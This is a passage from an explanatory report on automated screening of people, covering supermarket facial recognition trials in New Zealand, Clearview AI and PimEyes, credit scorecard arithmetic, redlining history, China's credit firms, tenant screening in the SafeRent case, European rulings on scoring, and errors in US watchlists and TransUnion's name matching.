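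The chain's own statistics give a stronger reason for doubt. Foodstuffs reported that serious incidents across all its stores fell 42% in April to June 2024 from the previous quarter, but fewer than one in ten of those stores were in the trial. Something other than the cameras must have caused much of that fall. An evaluation that mostly compares the same stores before and after could overstate the cameras' effect by including a general improvement, which is hard to separate out without good data from comparison stores. A trial in single stores also can't show whether the offenders who stayed away went on to threaten staff elsewhere.

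Later estimates were smaller. By the beginning of July 2026 the evaluator estimated that 369 serious incidents had been avoided since the trial began, and that serious harm had fallen by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%. Foodstuffs now puts the number avoided during the trial itself at 115, or about 16 a month, which leaves about 254 over the following 22 months, or fewer than 12 a month. The decline fits Sagen's argument that the deterrent effect of cameras fades, although estimates this rough could change for other reasons. The cameras probably reduced serious incidents in these stores, but the size of the reduction is quite uncertain.

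### Wrong approaches

One of the people staff approached by mistake was Te Ani Solomon, a Māori mother who had lived and worked in Rotorua for 12 years. Workers at New World Westend mistook her for a thief the store had banned, according to the NZ Herald. They made her leave even though she showed identification. The store called it a "genuine case of human error". RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reported that she took a case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, arguing that the technology was discriminatory.

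Scarlatti found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, and it attributed all nine to human failure. In two of them, staff asked the person to leave. Foodstuffs' general counsel said the company had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". How reassuring that figure is depends on which errors are counted and the total they are divided by.

| Errors counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
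| 534 alerts not confirmed | 225,972,004 scans | 2.4 per million |
| 534 alerts not confirmed | 1,742 alerts | 31% |
| 9 wrong approaches | 1,742 alerts | 0.5% |
| 9 wrong approaches | about 870 approaches | 1% |
| 117 possible failures of the staff check | 1,736 alerts | 6.7% |

As O'Shea argued, a customer's risk of humiliation is better measured per staff approach than per alert, because staff cannot wrongly eject someone they never speak to. Staff approached people after only about half of the alerts.

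The last row comes from Sagen's reading of the full inquiry report. The inquiry estimated that the staff check failed up to 13 times. In 70 more cases, the store's notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In 31 cases, staff had approached someone without recording a match, and three others were also unclear. Sagen adds these up to 117 "potential" failures, which is fair if they are described as potential, since most may have been correct alerts with poor notes. Still, the records behind the count of nine are too thin to rule out a much larger number.

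Foodstuffs also did not record shoppers' ethnicity, for privacy reasons, so the trial does not show whether errors affected Māori or Pacific shoppers more often.

The errors probably came from the technology as well as from people. In a passage Sagen quotes from the inquiry, the evaluator judged that the technology most likely made false approaches more common because it led staff to approach more people. Low-quality watchlist images contributed to one serious misidentification, and the inquiry said Foodstuffs should have checked them before the trial began. After two misidentifications that caused harm, the company raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5%, improved the images, changed the rules for checking alerts and retrained staff. The inquiry recorded no further harmful incidents, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*.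 Two incidents are too few to show which change helped, if any did.

Webster concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high, because the cameras scan everyone, but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists safeguards including the separate store lists, a ban on adding under-18s, and a system set up to identify only people who had done serious harm. His office also wanted Foodstuffs not to list people for lower-level offences such as shoplifting. The company's 2026 rules allow staff to add people who steal or try to steal "high-value items", a phrase that does not specify a minimum value.

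Survey results on face recognition in shops depend on the question asked. In a survey for the Commissioner, 41% of New Zealanders were concerned about shops using face recognition to identify people, and 31% were not. In the company's own survey, 79% of respondents said they would accept it even if it reduced harm by only 0.7%. *Facial Recognition in Supermarkets* (Dynon, 2025) treats the two results as contradictory, but they may be partly compatible, since the company's question asked people to assume a benefit. Sales at the trial stores did not detectably change, but this is weak evidence of consent because 95% of New Zealanders shop with one of two grocery groups in any given week.

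### Other shops follow

Other retailers had been waiting for the result. By early 2026 Foodstuffs' North and South Island cooperatives had the cameras in a total of 28 supermarkets, and Briscoe Group was trying them in 18 homeware and sports shops, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. Foodstuffs South Island reported 531 confirmed matches and no misidentifications in its own three-month trial. In May the hardware chain Bunnings began extending the technology to another 32 North Island stores, according to B2B News' *Bunnings rolls out facial recognition across North Island stores* (2026). Bunnings also plans to use it in Australia from early 2027, after a tribunal there partly overturned a privacy ruling against the company.

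Woolworths New Zealand, the other big grocery group, said in December 2026 that it was trying the cameras in two Auckland supermarkets. It told RNZ that incidents involving weapons such as knives and machetes had risen 360% in four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). Before the trial, it tested four suppliers' systems in a part of a support office closed to customers, checking their accuracy and how alerts reached staff. A new code on biometric data covers the trial and requires companies to show that the technology is necessary and proportionate.

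### Rite Aid and American shops

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition without most of these safeguards. Between 2012 and 2020, it ran the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Because of false matches, staff followed customers, confronted them in front of others and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the company in December 2023.

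According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid did not test the accuracy of its face recognition system before using it and filled its watchlist with poor images, some from staff phones and news stories. It also failed to train staff properly or track false matches. In one five-day period, a single watchlist image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. One person could not have made all those visits, so a simple check of the alert records would have revealed the fault. False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities.

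Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system years earlier. It nevertheless accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025, while the ban was still in force.

Other American retailers kept using the technology. In January 2026, signs at Wegmans supermarkets in New York City warned shoppers that the chain might collect data on their faces, eyes and voices. Wegmans then said it used face recognition in a small fraction of its stores, where it saw a higher risk, to identify people it had already flagged for misconduct. It denied collecting eye or voice data. City law requires shops to post such signs but not to ask for consent.

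### Clearview AI, from private users to police

A shop can search only for people on its own list. Clearview AI, which supplies American police, removed that limit with a database of photographs from the internet. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz began building it in 2017. A user uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back matching photographs with links to the pages they came from, which often give the person's name.

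Some of Clearview AI's earliest users were private. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2020 that the company had given its app to investors, potential investors and their friends. John Catsimatidis, a billionaire who owns a New York grocery chain, used it to find out who his daughter was having dinner with, and tried it in one of his shops to catch people stealing ice cream. Police officers began using the app widely only afterwards, many of them on free trials that their departments had not arranged. A client list that leaked to BuzzFeed News in February 2020 included retailers such as Macy's, Walmart and Best Buy, although some of the organisations listed had only tried the service.

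The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face data. In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals across the United States access to its database. It also agreed to stop doing business in Illinois for five years, including with state and local police, and to stop offering individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge.

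The settlement, reached under a single state's privacy law, made police the main customers of a tool that began with private customers. It binds only Clearview, so it does not stop a competitor from copying the same photographs. It also left Clearview free to sell its matching software without the database.

### Face search for individuals

Anyone can upload a photograph of a face to PimEyes, a search engine that Polish engineers started in 2017, and subscribers can see which websites carry similar faces. The company says people should search only for themselves, which can help them find intimate pictures posted without their permission. But it has no reliable way to tell whether an uploaded photograph shows the person uploading it.

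In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated such a search using a pair of glasses. They streamed video from Meta's camera-equipped Ray-Bans to a computer, which picked out faces and sent them to PimEyes. Their program used a language model to work out a name from the resulting web pages, then looked up that name on sites that sell home addresses and phone numbers. The students did not release their code, but every component was already on sale or free to use. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning face recognition for its glasses, under the internal name Name Tag.

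The false-alert formula matters much more for these searches. Clearview's database held roughly 30 billion images when the National Academies described it. At that size, a false match rate of one in a billion would still produce about 30 wrong matches per search, so a person has to choose among results that can include lookalikes. A supermarket can require two trained employees to compare the pictures before anyone approaches a customer, but a man wearing the glasses on a train has only his own judgement and may already have the wrong woman's home address.

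## Risk scores in credit and housing

A risk score applies to everyone who asks for a loan or a flat, whereas a shop can use its cameras to shut out only the people on its list. Anyone who scores below the threshold, which lenders call the *cut-off*, is turned down. The lender knows who the applicant is but not whether she will repay.

### From a credit history to a number

Lenders express that uncertainty as odds. If 30 of every 31 people with a given record repaid their loans, the odds of repayment are 30 to 1 and the risk of default is about 3.2%. A *scorecard* is a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant, and the total corresponds to the applicant's odds of repayment. Scorecards are still widely used, especially for consumer loans, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026).

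A developer starts with old loans with known outcomes and sorts the borrowers into groups by each characteristic. Suppose 40% of the people who defaulted had missed a payment in the year before they applied, compared with 20% of those who repaid. The *weight of evidence* of a missed payment is the natural logarithm of 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or −0.69. A year with no missed payments has a weight of ln(0.80 ÷ 0.60), or +0.29. A statistical method called logistic regression then combines the weights for all the characteristics into an estimate of the logarithm of the odds, allowing for overlap between some of them.

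Few loan officers want to work with logarithms, so the developer rescales the result:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds), where factor = points to double the odds ÷ ln 2.

Suppose a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, and wants every 20 points to double the odds. The factor is 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9. Odds of 15 to 1 then give a score of 580, and odds of 60 to 1 give 620. If the regression leaves the weights above unchanged, a missed payment takes off 20 points and a clean year adds about 8.

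The choice of scale is arbitrary. Datrics' *Scorecard*, a software vendor's guide, sets 600 points at odds of 50 to 1, which would give our 30-to-1 applicant only 585. In *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014), a score of 400 on the formula for instalment loans means a default risk of about 3%, roughly the same as 602 on our earlier scale. Lenders therefore have to be careful when they replace one model with another. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes a way to rescale a new model's output so that a given score carries the same odds as before.

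### Where to put the cut-off

Take 10,000 invented applicants scored on the first scale, of whom 700 would default.

| Score | Would repay | Would default | Good payers refused if this is the cut-off | Defaulters accepted if this is the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 1,050 | 280 | 0 | 700 |
| 560 | 1,350 | 180 | 1,050 | 420 |
| 580 | 1,500 | 100 | 2,400 | 240 |
| 600 | 3,000 | 100 | 3,900 | 140 |
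| 620 | 2,400 | 40 | 6,900 | 40 |

Raising the cut-off from 560 to 580 excludes 180 defaulters and 1,350 people who would have repaid. Raising it again to 600 excludes only 100 more defaulters, along with another 1,500 good payers. A lender that loses £3,000 on a default and earns £200 on a good loan breaks even when it rejects 15 good payers for each defaulter. It would gain nothing from the increase to 600, so it should stop at 580.

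At that point the lender refuses 2,860 people, 84% of whom would have repaid. Treated as alerts, these refusals have a precision of 16%, far below the 69% in New Zealand's supermarket trial. The lender is acting rationally, because it loses fifteen times as much on a default as it gains on a good loan, but its calculation leaves out the harm to refused applicants. Because nobody lends them the money, neither side finds out whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

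*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that developers usually have to leave race and gender out of the inputs. Other inputs can carry much of the same information. The address was the most notorious example in American housing.

### Redlining and the federal maps

Redlining means refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, typically because of who lives there. Its history is the best-known argument that private risk rating came from the state. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency created in 1933 to refinance the mortgages of struggling homeowners, mapped more than 200 cities in the second half of the 1930s. It graded neighbourhoods from A to D, coloured the D areas red, and gave nearly every Black neighbourhood a D. In the popular account, which the historian Kenneth Jackson did much to establish in the 1980s, private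 lenders got access to these maps and used them to decide where to lend. Community activists in Chicago coined the word "redlining" in the late 1960s, according to Planetizen's *Rethinking Redlining*.

Fishback, Rose and colleagues tested the account in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2021), using more than 16,000 loans from land records in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. They placed each loan on the HOLC's maps and looked up the borrowers in the census. The HOLC had made 90% of its loans before it started mapping, and many went to areas it would later colour red. Black families made up 4% of Baltimore's homeowners and about 10% of the HOLC's borrowers there.

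By contrast, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934 to insure mortgages made by private lenders, insured very few loans to Black borrowers. The researchers found 25 among 3,540 insured loans in Baltimore, one in Greensboro and none in Peoria. This pattern was present from the FHA's first loans in 1935, before the HOLC finished its maps of these cities in 1937 and 1938, and it hardly changed afterwards.

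The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) had its own method. In January 1935 it published a study of Peoria using data on all 1,167 city blocks. Its 1936 manual told valuers to look for "incompatible racial and social groups" nearby. Almost none of its rating maps survive, because the agency apparently destroyed them after a lawsuit in 1969. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) suggests that the maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) get so much attention partly because officials preserved them.

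Private lenders had good reason to learn which mortgages the FHA would approve, since its insurance covered their losses. In January 1937 a Baltimore lender wrote in the FHA's journal that an approval on one house gave him "a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties", and that other local institutions felt the same. One lender's account in the agency's journal is thin evidence of how many others used approvals this way. Savings and loan associations often avoided the FHA program and kept lending where the FHA would not insure loans.

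### The case for the maps

Other economists do find that the HOLC's maps mattered. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder) compares people living within a quarter of a mile of each other on opposite sides of a map boundary, in 149 cities. Because the two sides often differed before the maps were drawn, the economists compared these boundaries with imaginary ones elsewhere in the same cities, weighted to have the same earlier gaps and trends. Over the following decades, the lower-graded side ended up with less home ownership, lower house values and more segregation. They estimate that the maps explain 15% to 30% of the later gap between C and D areas in home ownership and in the Black share of residents, and 40% of the gap in house values.

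This contradicts Fishback, Rose and colleagues less directly than it seems to. In Chicago, where a version of the FHA's map survives, the FHA and HOLC maps gave the same grade to areas holding about 82% of the city's population. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their estimates include the FHA's effect where the two sets of lines coincide.

A second test is less open to other explanations. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, and home ownership, house values and rents fell in cities just above that size relative to cities just below it. Because the FHA insured loans in both groups, this suggests that the mapping programme had an effect of its own, at least in small cities, though it does not show how.

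Historians still argue about whether lenders saw the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) maps. NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) repeats the usual view among sceptics that the HOLC never released them to private lenders. Reaves, Newton and colleagues argue in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation Maps* (2026) that the HOLC's parent agency did share them.

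There is better evidence that the parent agency spread the technique, which would let lenders draw maps without borrowing the government's. In *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story*, Brown (2023) quotes the agency's journal from August 1936, where it boasted that "several hundred institutions" had begun to make security maps after seeing its own. In 1937 the FHA invited lenders to consult maps showing the percentage of non-white residents on each block, and in 1938 it printed a Los Angeles bank's map as a model.

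The ideas did not start with the government, however. The HOLC's staff drew up the grades with local brokers and lenders, and described the result as a composite of their opinions. In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2020) found that in 1930, before any map existed, house prices already dropped by 9% across what would become the line between C and D. They estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in the lowest grade. Earlier discrimination had pushed most of them into the poorest districts.

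The state-to-private account holds up only for the FHA's role. Estate agents and lenders were rating neighbourhoods by race before 1933. The FHA turned the practice into a national standard, backed it with public insurance and taught it to the industry. A firm could adopt the standard without receiving a secret map.

The modern credit score, by contrast, began in the private sector. Fair, Isaac and Company, founded in 1956, sold scorecards to lenders and launched its general-purpose FICO score in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, recommended the score, and it became nearly compulsory for an ordinary home loan.

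### China's central bank and the eight firms

In China the state had the data first, then invited private firms into the credit reporting business and later largely took it back. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, has run a national register of personal borrowing since 2006, but the register held little information on the many people who had never taken a bank loan. In January 2015 the bank told eight companies to prepare to offer personal credit reports. They included Tencent's credit arm, a subsidiary of the insurer Ping An, and Sesame Credit, which belonged to Ant, the payments affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

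Sesame Credit scored users from 350 to 950, partly on how they shopped and paid through Ant's Alipay app. People with high scores could skip the deposit on a hotel room or a hired bicycle. None of the eight firms got its own licence. In 2017 Wan Cunzhi, who ran the central bank's credit-reporting bureau, explained that each firm wanted to keep its data inside its own business, so none could see a borrower's whole position. The firms also had a conflict of interest, because they sold loans and goods to the people they rated, and they used scores for purposes that had little to do with lending.

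In 2018 the central bank instead licensed a joint company, Baihang Credit. A state-backed industry association took 36%, and each of the eight firms took 8%. A second company, Pudao Credit, got a licence at the end of 2020. Its largest shareholder was a holding company owned by the city of Beijing. Rules in force since 2022 require platforms that supply personal data for lending decisions to go through licensed companies. Sesame Credit remains as a feature of Alipay, used mostly to waive deposits.

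In 2026 the central bank's credit register is still the record that matters most to a Chinese borrower, and the state can change it by decree. Under a one-off measure that began in January, the bank stopped showing overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower had repaid them by the end of March.

China's official social credit system consists mainly of blacklists and compliance records, many of them about companies. Neither it nor the commercial scores amount to the single national "social credit score" described in many Western reports, an idea that also lies behind the EU's ban on social scoring. The official system and the commercial scores did connect in one case. From 2015, the Supreme People's Court gave Sesame Credit its list of people who had defied court judgments, and Sesame lowered their scores. Through a private score, the state's penalty then took effect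 in places the court did not reach.

### When a credit record decides who gets a flat

Lenders built credit records to predict whether people would repay loans, and American landlords now use them to choose tenants. SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score from 200 to 800 that combines credit history with bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. According to the complaint, as summarised in Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), the landlord sets a minimum score but cannot change the algorithm, and SafeRent does not disclose how much each factor counts.

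Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that paid about 69% of her rent directly to the landlord. The management company turned her down because of her SafeRent score. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid rent on time or early for 16 years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. She ended up paying $200 more in a less desirable area.

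The score ignored the voucher, which reduces the rent a landlord loses when a tenant stops paying. If a public agency pays 69% of the rent whatever happens, the landlord loses only 31% as much. On the scale above, a landlord who broke even at odds of 15 to 1 without the voucher would break even at about 4.7 to 1 with it, which lowers the sensible cut-off from 580 to about 546. This figure is only illustrative, because SafeRent's scale is different and landlords also worry about damage and the cost of eviction. Still, a score that predicts missed payments well can lead a landlord to refuse a tenant wrongly if the cut-off doesn't account for the voucher.

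Louis and another applicant sued in 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids racial discrimination in housing. They argued that SafeRent's algorithm had a *disparate impact*, because a rule that relies on credit history will refuse more Black and Hispanic applicants even if race is not an input. They cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

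SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but the landlord's agent had told Louis that it couldn't override SafeRent. The federal government intervened to argue that the Act covers screening companies (Justice Department, *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*). In July 2023 Kelley agreed and let the case go ahead.

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether SafeRent's score discriminated. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for applicants, and admitted no fault. For five years, it may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with housing vouchers unless independent experts have validated the model for fairness (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*). Landlords who ask for a score must certify that the applicant has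 no voucher (Bloomberg Law, *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved*, 2024).

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) starts the five years on the date SafeRent confirms that it has made the changes, so the court still supervises the settlement in 2026. The settlement does not bind SafeRent's competitors, and landlords can still reject a voucher holder after reading her credit history themselves.

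### What American law gives the person scored

The main American statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, is much older than these products. It covers companies that assemble reports on people for lenders, employers, insurers and landlords, and requires them to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". A jury found that TransUnion had broken this requirement when it flagged people as possible matches for a government terrorist list based on their names. Anyone who refuses an applicant because of a report must tell the applicant so and name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then see their file and dispute an entry, and the company normally has 30 days to check the disputed entry and delete whatever it can't verify.

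These duties greatly help a person whose file contains someone else's debts. They would have done little for Louis, who objected to the use of her credit history and not to errors in it, because accurate information can still support a bad inference.

Legal safeguards also fail if the applicant never learns what is in the file. Mikhail Arroyo's mother applied for him to move into her building after an accident left him severely disabled. SafeRent, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, reported an arrest for minor theft from the year before the accident. The landlord refused him, and staff did not tell his mother why. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, Judge Vanessa Bryant (2023) rejected the family's housing discrimination claim but found that the company had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act. She awarded $1,000 in statutory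 damages and $3,000 in punitive damages. Awards this small do not threaten a national screening business unless thousands of people sue together.

A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, which is hard when a complex model produced the score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whose estimated default risk rises from 10% to 20% when the lender includes her revolving credit, such as card balances. On the scale above, this lowers her score from 565 to 542. A lender could fairly name the cards as a reason for refusing her. But the 23 points measure how much the information changed the estimate, so she can't conclude that paying off the cards would raise her score by the same amount.

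The accuracy, notice and dispute duties remain in force in 2026, but with less federal support. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance on how the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to background checks and to requests for one's own file. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the theory the Justice Department had supported in Louis's case. Tenants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, because the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

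### SCHUFA and the European answer

European law addresses the problem Louis faced, where the scorer and the user each say that the other decided. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gives banks a probability that a person will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her in general terms how scoring works but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It added that it only gave its customers information and that they made the decisions.

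The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes such a decision when it produces a score on which a bank "draws strongly". The case involved a woman whose loan application a bank had rejected because of her score. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, she would have had a right to an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from the bureau, which did.

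Credit scoring remains legal after the ruling. The GDPR still allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a national law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. The ruling also applies only where the lender relies "strongly" on the score. A bank can say that its staff weigh the score with other things, and an applicant has little means of checking whether they do.

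In February 2025 the same court ruled on the right to an explanation, in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the credit bureau had used and how. The bureau did not have to hand over its algorithm. Where it claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator had to see the material and weigh the bureau's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

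Germany's government drafted a law in 2024 specifying which data credit scores could use, but its coalition collapsed before parliament passed it. SCHUFA moved on its own to a simpler score, scheduled for March 2026, which adds up points for twelve published criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. This is closer to older scorecards, which people could add up themselves. A new EU directive on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026. Borrowers assessed by automated means can ask for a human review and a clear explanation, and lenders may not use data from social networks to judge whether they can repay.

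## Watchlists and suspicion alerts run by firms

Besides credit scores, credit bureaus have sold cruder alerts that warn a business when a customer may be a wanted criminal. These alerts come from watchlists, and how much harm they do depends on who adds the names, how customers are matched to them, and whether names are ever removed.

### How a name gets on a list and off it

The workings of the American government's terrorist watchlist are unusually well documented because people who believe they are on it have sued. Federal agencies nominate people, and a centre run by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) reviews the nominations. *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* (2021), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit appeals court in one of these suits, reports about 113,000 nominations a year, of which the centre accepted around 99%. That rate could mean that agencies nominate carefully or that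 reviewers rarely reject even weak nominations.

A nominator needs specific information that creates a reasonable suspicion that someone is involved in terrorism or intends to be. The centre may weigh travel history, associates, financial transactions, and ethnic or religious affiliations. This process is predictive, whereas a shop's list usually starts with an incident. Facewatch, the British firm behind the cameras at Sainsbury's, also works from reasonable suspicion, but of an act that a witness saw or a camera recorded. That evidence is narrower and easier to check, although the people who check it work for the shop or its supplier.

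When police stop a driver who may be on the terrorist watchlist, they are supposed to telephone the FBI's centre, where an analyst decides whether the driver is the person listed. This gives the government a second opinion from someone who is not at the roadside, whereas a supermarket relies on two of its own staff for this check. But *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 12 of the 26 police bodies asked in four states said officers did not consistently report possible watchlist encounters.

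People on a watchlist rarely find out. The FBI tells police not to mention the terrorist watchlist, and the government will neither confirm nor deny that anyone is on it. The Fourth Circuit accepted the government's argument that a terrorist group could otherwise learn which of its members were unlisted and send them through airports. Shops have a weaker case for secrecy. In Britain or New Zealand, shoppers can ask a company for the data it holds about them, though most people will only think to ask after a guard has stopped them.

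Agencies review their own nominations of American citizens and permanent residents every year, and the FBI's centre reviews these entries twice a year. About 15,000 travellers a year complain to the Department of Homeland Security, and 98% of them turn out to have no connection with anyone on the list. The government reassesses the entries of the remaining 300 or so, but the letter it sends them does not disclose whether they were listed. According to a separate GAO report, some people had stayed on the list after there was no longer a good reason. The auditors made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in March 2025, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

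Removal may also be temporary. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List, a subset of the watchlist, but the Supreme Court let his lawsuit continue because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back on it.

### The terrorist watchlist in private hands

For years officials said they did not generally share the watchlist with private bodies. In September 2018 a government lawyer told Judge Anthony Trenga in the *Elhady* case that the FBI's centre "does not work with private partners". Trenga ordered the government to be more specific. In February 2019 the centre's deputy director acknowledged that 1,441 private entities were permitted to access the list, according to the Associated Press article *Feds Share Terror Watchlist With 1,400 Private Groups*. He said they all had some connection to criminal justice, and gave private university police,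 hospital security staff and private prisons as examples. He did not name them all, and it was unclear how they could use the list.

The government had reasons to share the watchlist with private organisations. A guard at a chemical plant may be the first to meet someone planning an attack, and a government watchdog complained in 2007 that the list reached too few of the private organisations that needed it. But the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to know whether hospitals were turning away visitors and employers were dismissing staff because of the list.

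In September 2019 Trenga ruled for the plaintiffs (Singer-Emery, 2019, *Government's Management of the Terrorist Screening Database Violates Citizens' Constitutional Rights*). The Fourth Circuit reversed the ruling in March 2021. It rejected the claim about private access mainly because the plaintiffs had shown only that companies could look at the list and had not identified an employer who had looked and then refused someone a job. One man who blamed the list for losing his job had admitted in a deposition that he and his manager did not get along.

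The judges also relied on *Paul v. Davis*, a Supreme Court case from 1976. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, had sent more than 800 local businesses a list of shoplifters that wrongly included Edward Davis. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation did not, on its own, deprive him of a liberty the Constitution protects. In the terrorist case, the Fourth Circuit added that the government does not order companies to refuse anyone, but gives them information and lets them choose what to do with it.

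This reasoning creates a problem for listed people, because the state can say that the firm made the decision, while the constitutional right to a fair procedure binds the state and generally not the firm. Responsibility was split in the same way between the company that scored Louis and the landlord that refused her, but a housing statute gave the judge a way around the problem.

Private entities still have access to watchlist data. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) describes sharing with "certain domestic and foreign private entities", and the GAO reports that private security officials can receive watchlist information through a Homeland Security network. Senator Warren's office (2023) put the number of private recipients at more than 500. The fall from 1,441 might reflect tighter access, or the newer figure might count only those who actually receive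 data, not everyone with permission. Outsiders can't tell which because the government has not revealed who the recipients are. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* criticizes this secrecy.

The rules for watchlist users outside the federal government are looser than the rules for adding names. Federal agencies last updated their shared guidance in 2023, but it does not specifically cover the state and local police who search the list. The FBI audits each state's use of the police database every three years, but the GAO found that the FBI does not make sure states train users in watchlist policy.

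### TransUnion and the names on a Treasury list

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, which anyone can use without permission. Doing business with people on the list is generally illegal, so a car dealer has a reason to check every buyer. In 2002 the credit bureau TransUnion began selling this check as an addition to its credit reports.

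According to the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion's software compared only the customer's first and last names with those on the list. If both names matched, TransUnion added an alert to the report. In an earlier case, Sandra Cortez had trouble buying a car in 2005 because her name resembled that of a listed person born 27 years after her. A jury found against TransUnion, but the company kept matching by name alone.

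TransUnion already held its customers' dates of birth, and comparing them with those on the Treasury's list would have removed nearly all of these errors. If adults' dates of birth are spread evenly over 60 years, two unrelated people with the same name have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of sharing one. The Treasury does not have a date of birth for everyone it lists, and some dates are wrong, so a careful firm would still have to check some cases by hand.

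On 27 February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After the couple agreed a price, the dealer ran a credit check. A salesman then told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name.

Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The copy it sent left out the alert. TransUnion told him about the possible match in a separate letter, which did not include the legally required summary of his rights. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a holiday in Mexico.

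He sued in 2012 on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during those months and had kept the alerts on the other 6,332 in its own files. The jury nonetheless awarded everyone the same amount, and an appeal court then reduced the punitive damages.

| Award | Per person | People | Total |
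|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | $7,337 | 8,185 | $60.1 million |
| Appeal court, 2020 | $4,921 | 8,185 | $40.3 million |
| Appeal court's rate, only for people whose reports went out | $4,921 | 1,853 | $9.1 million |

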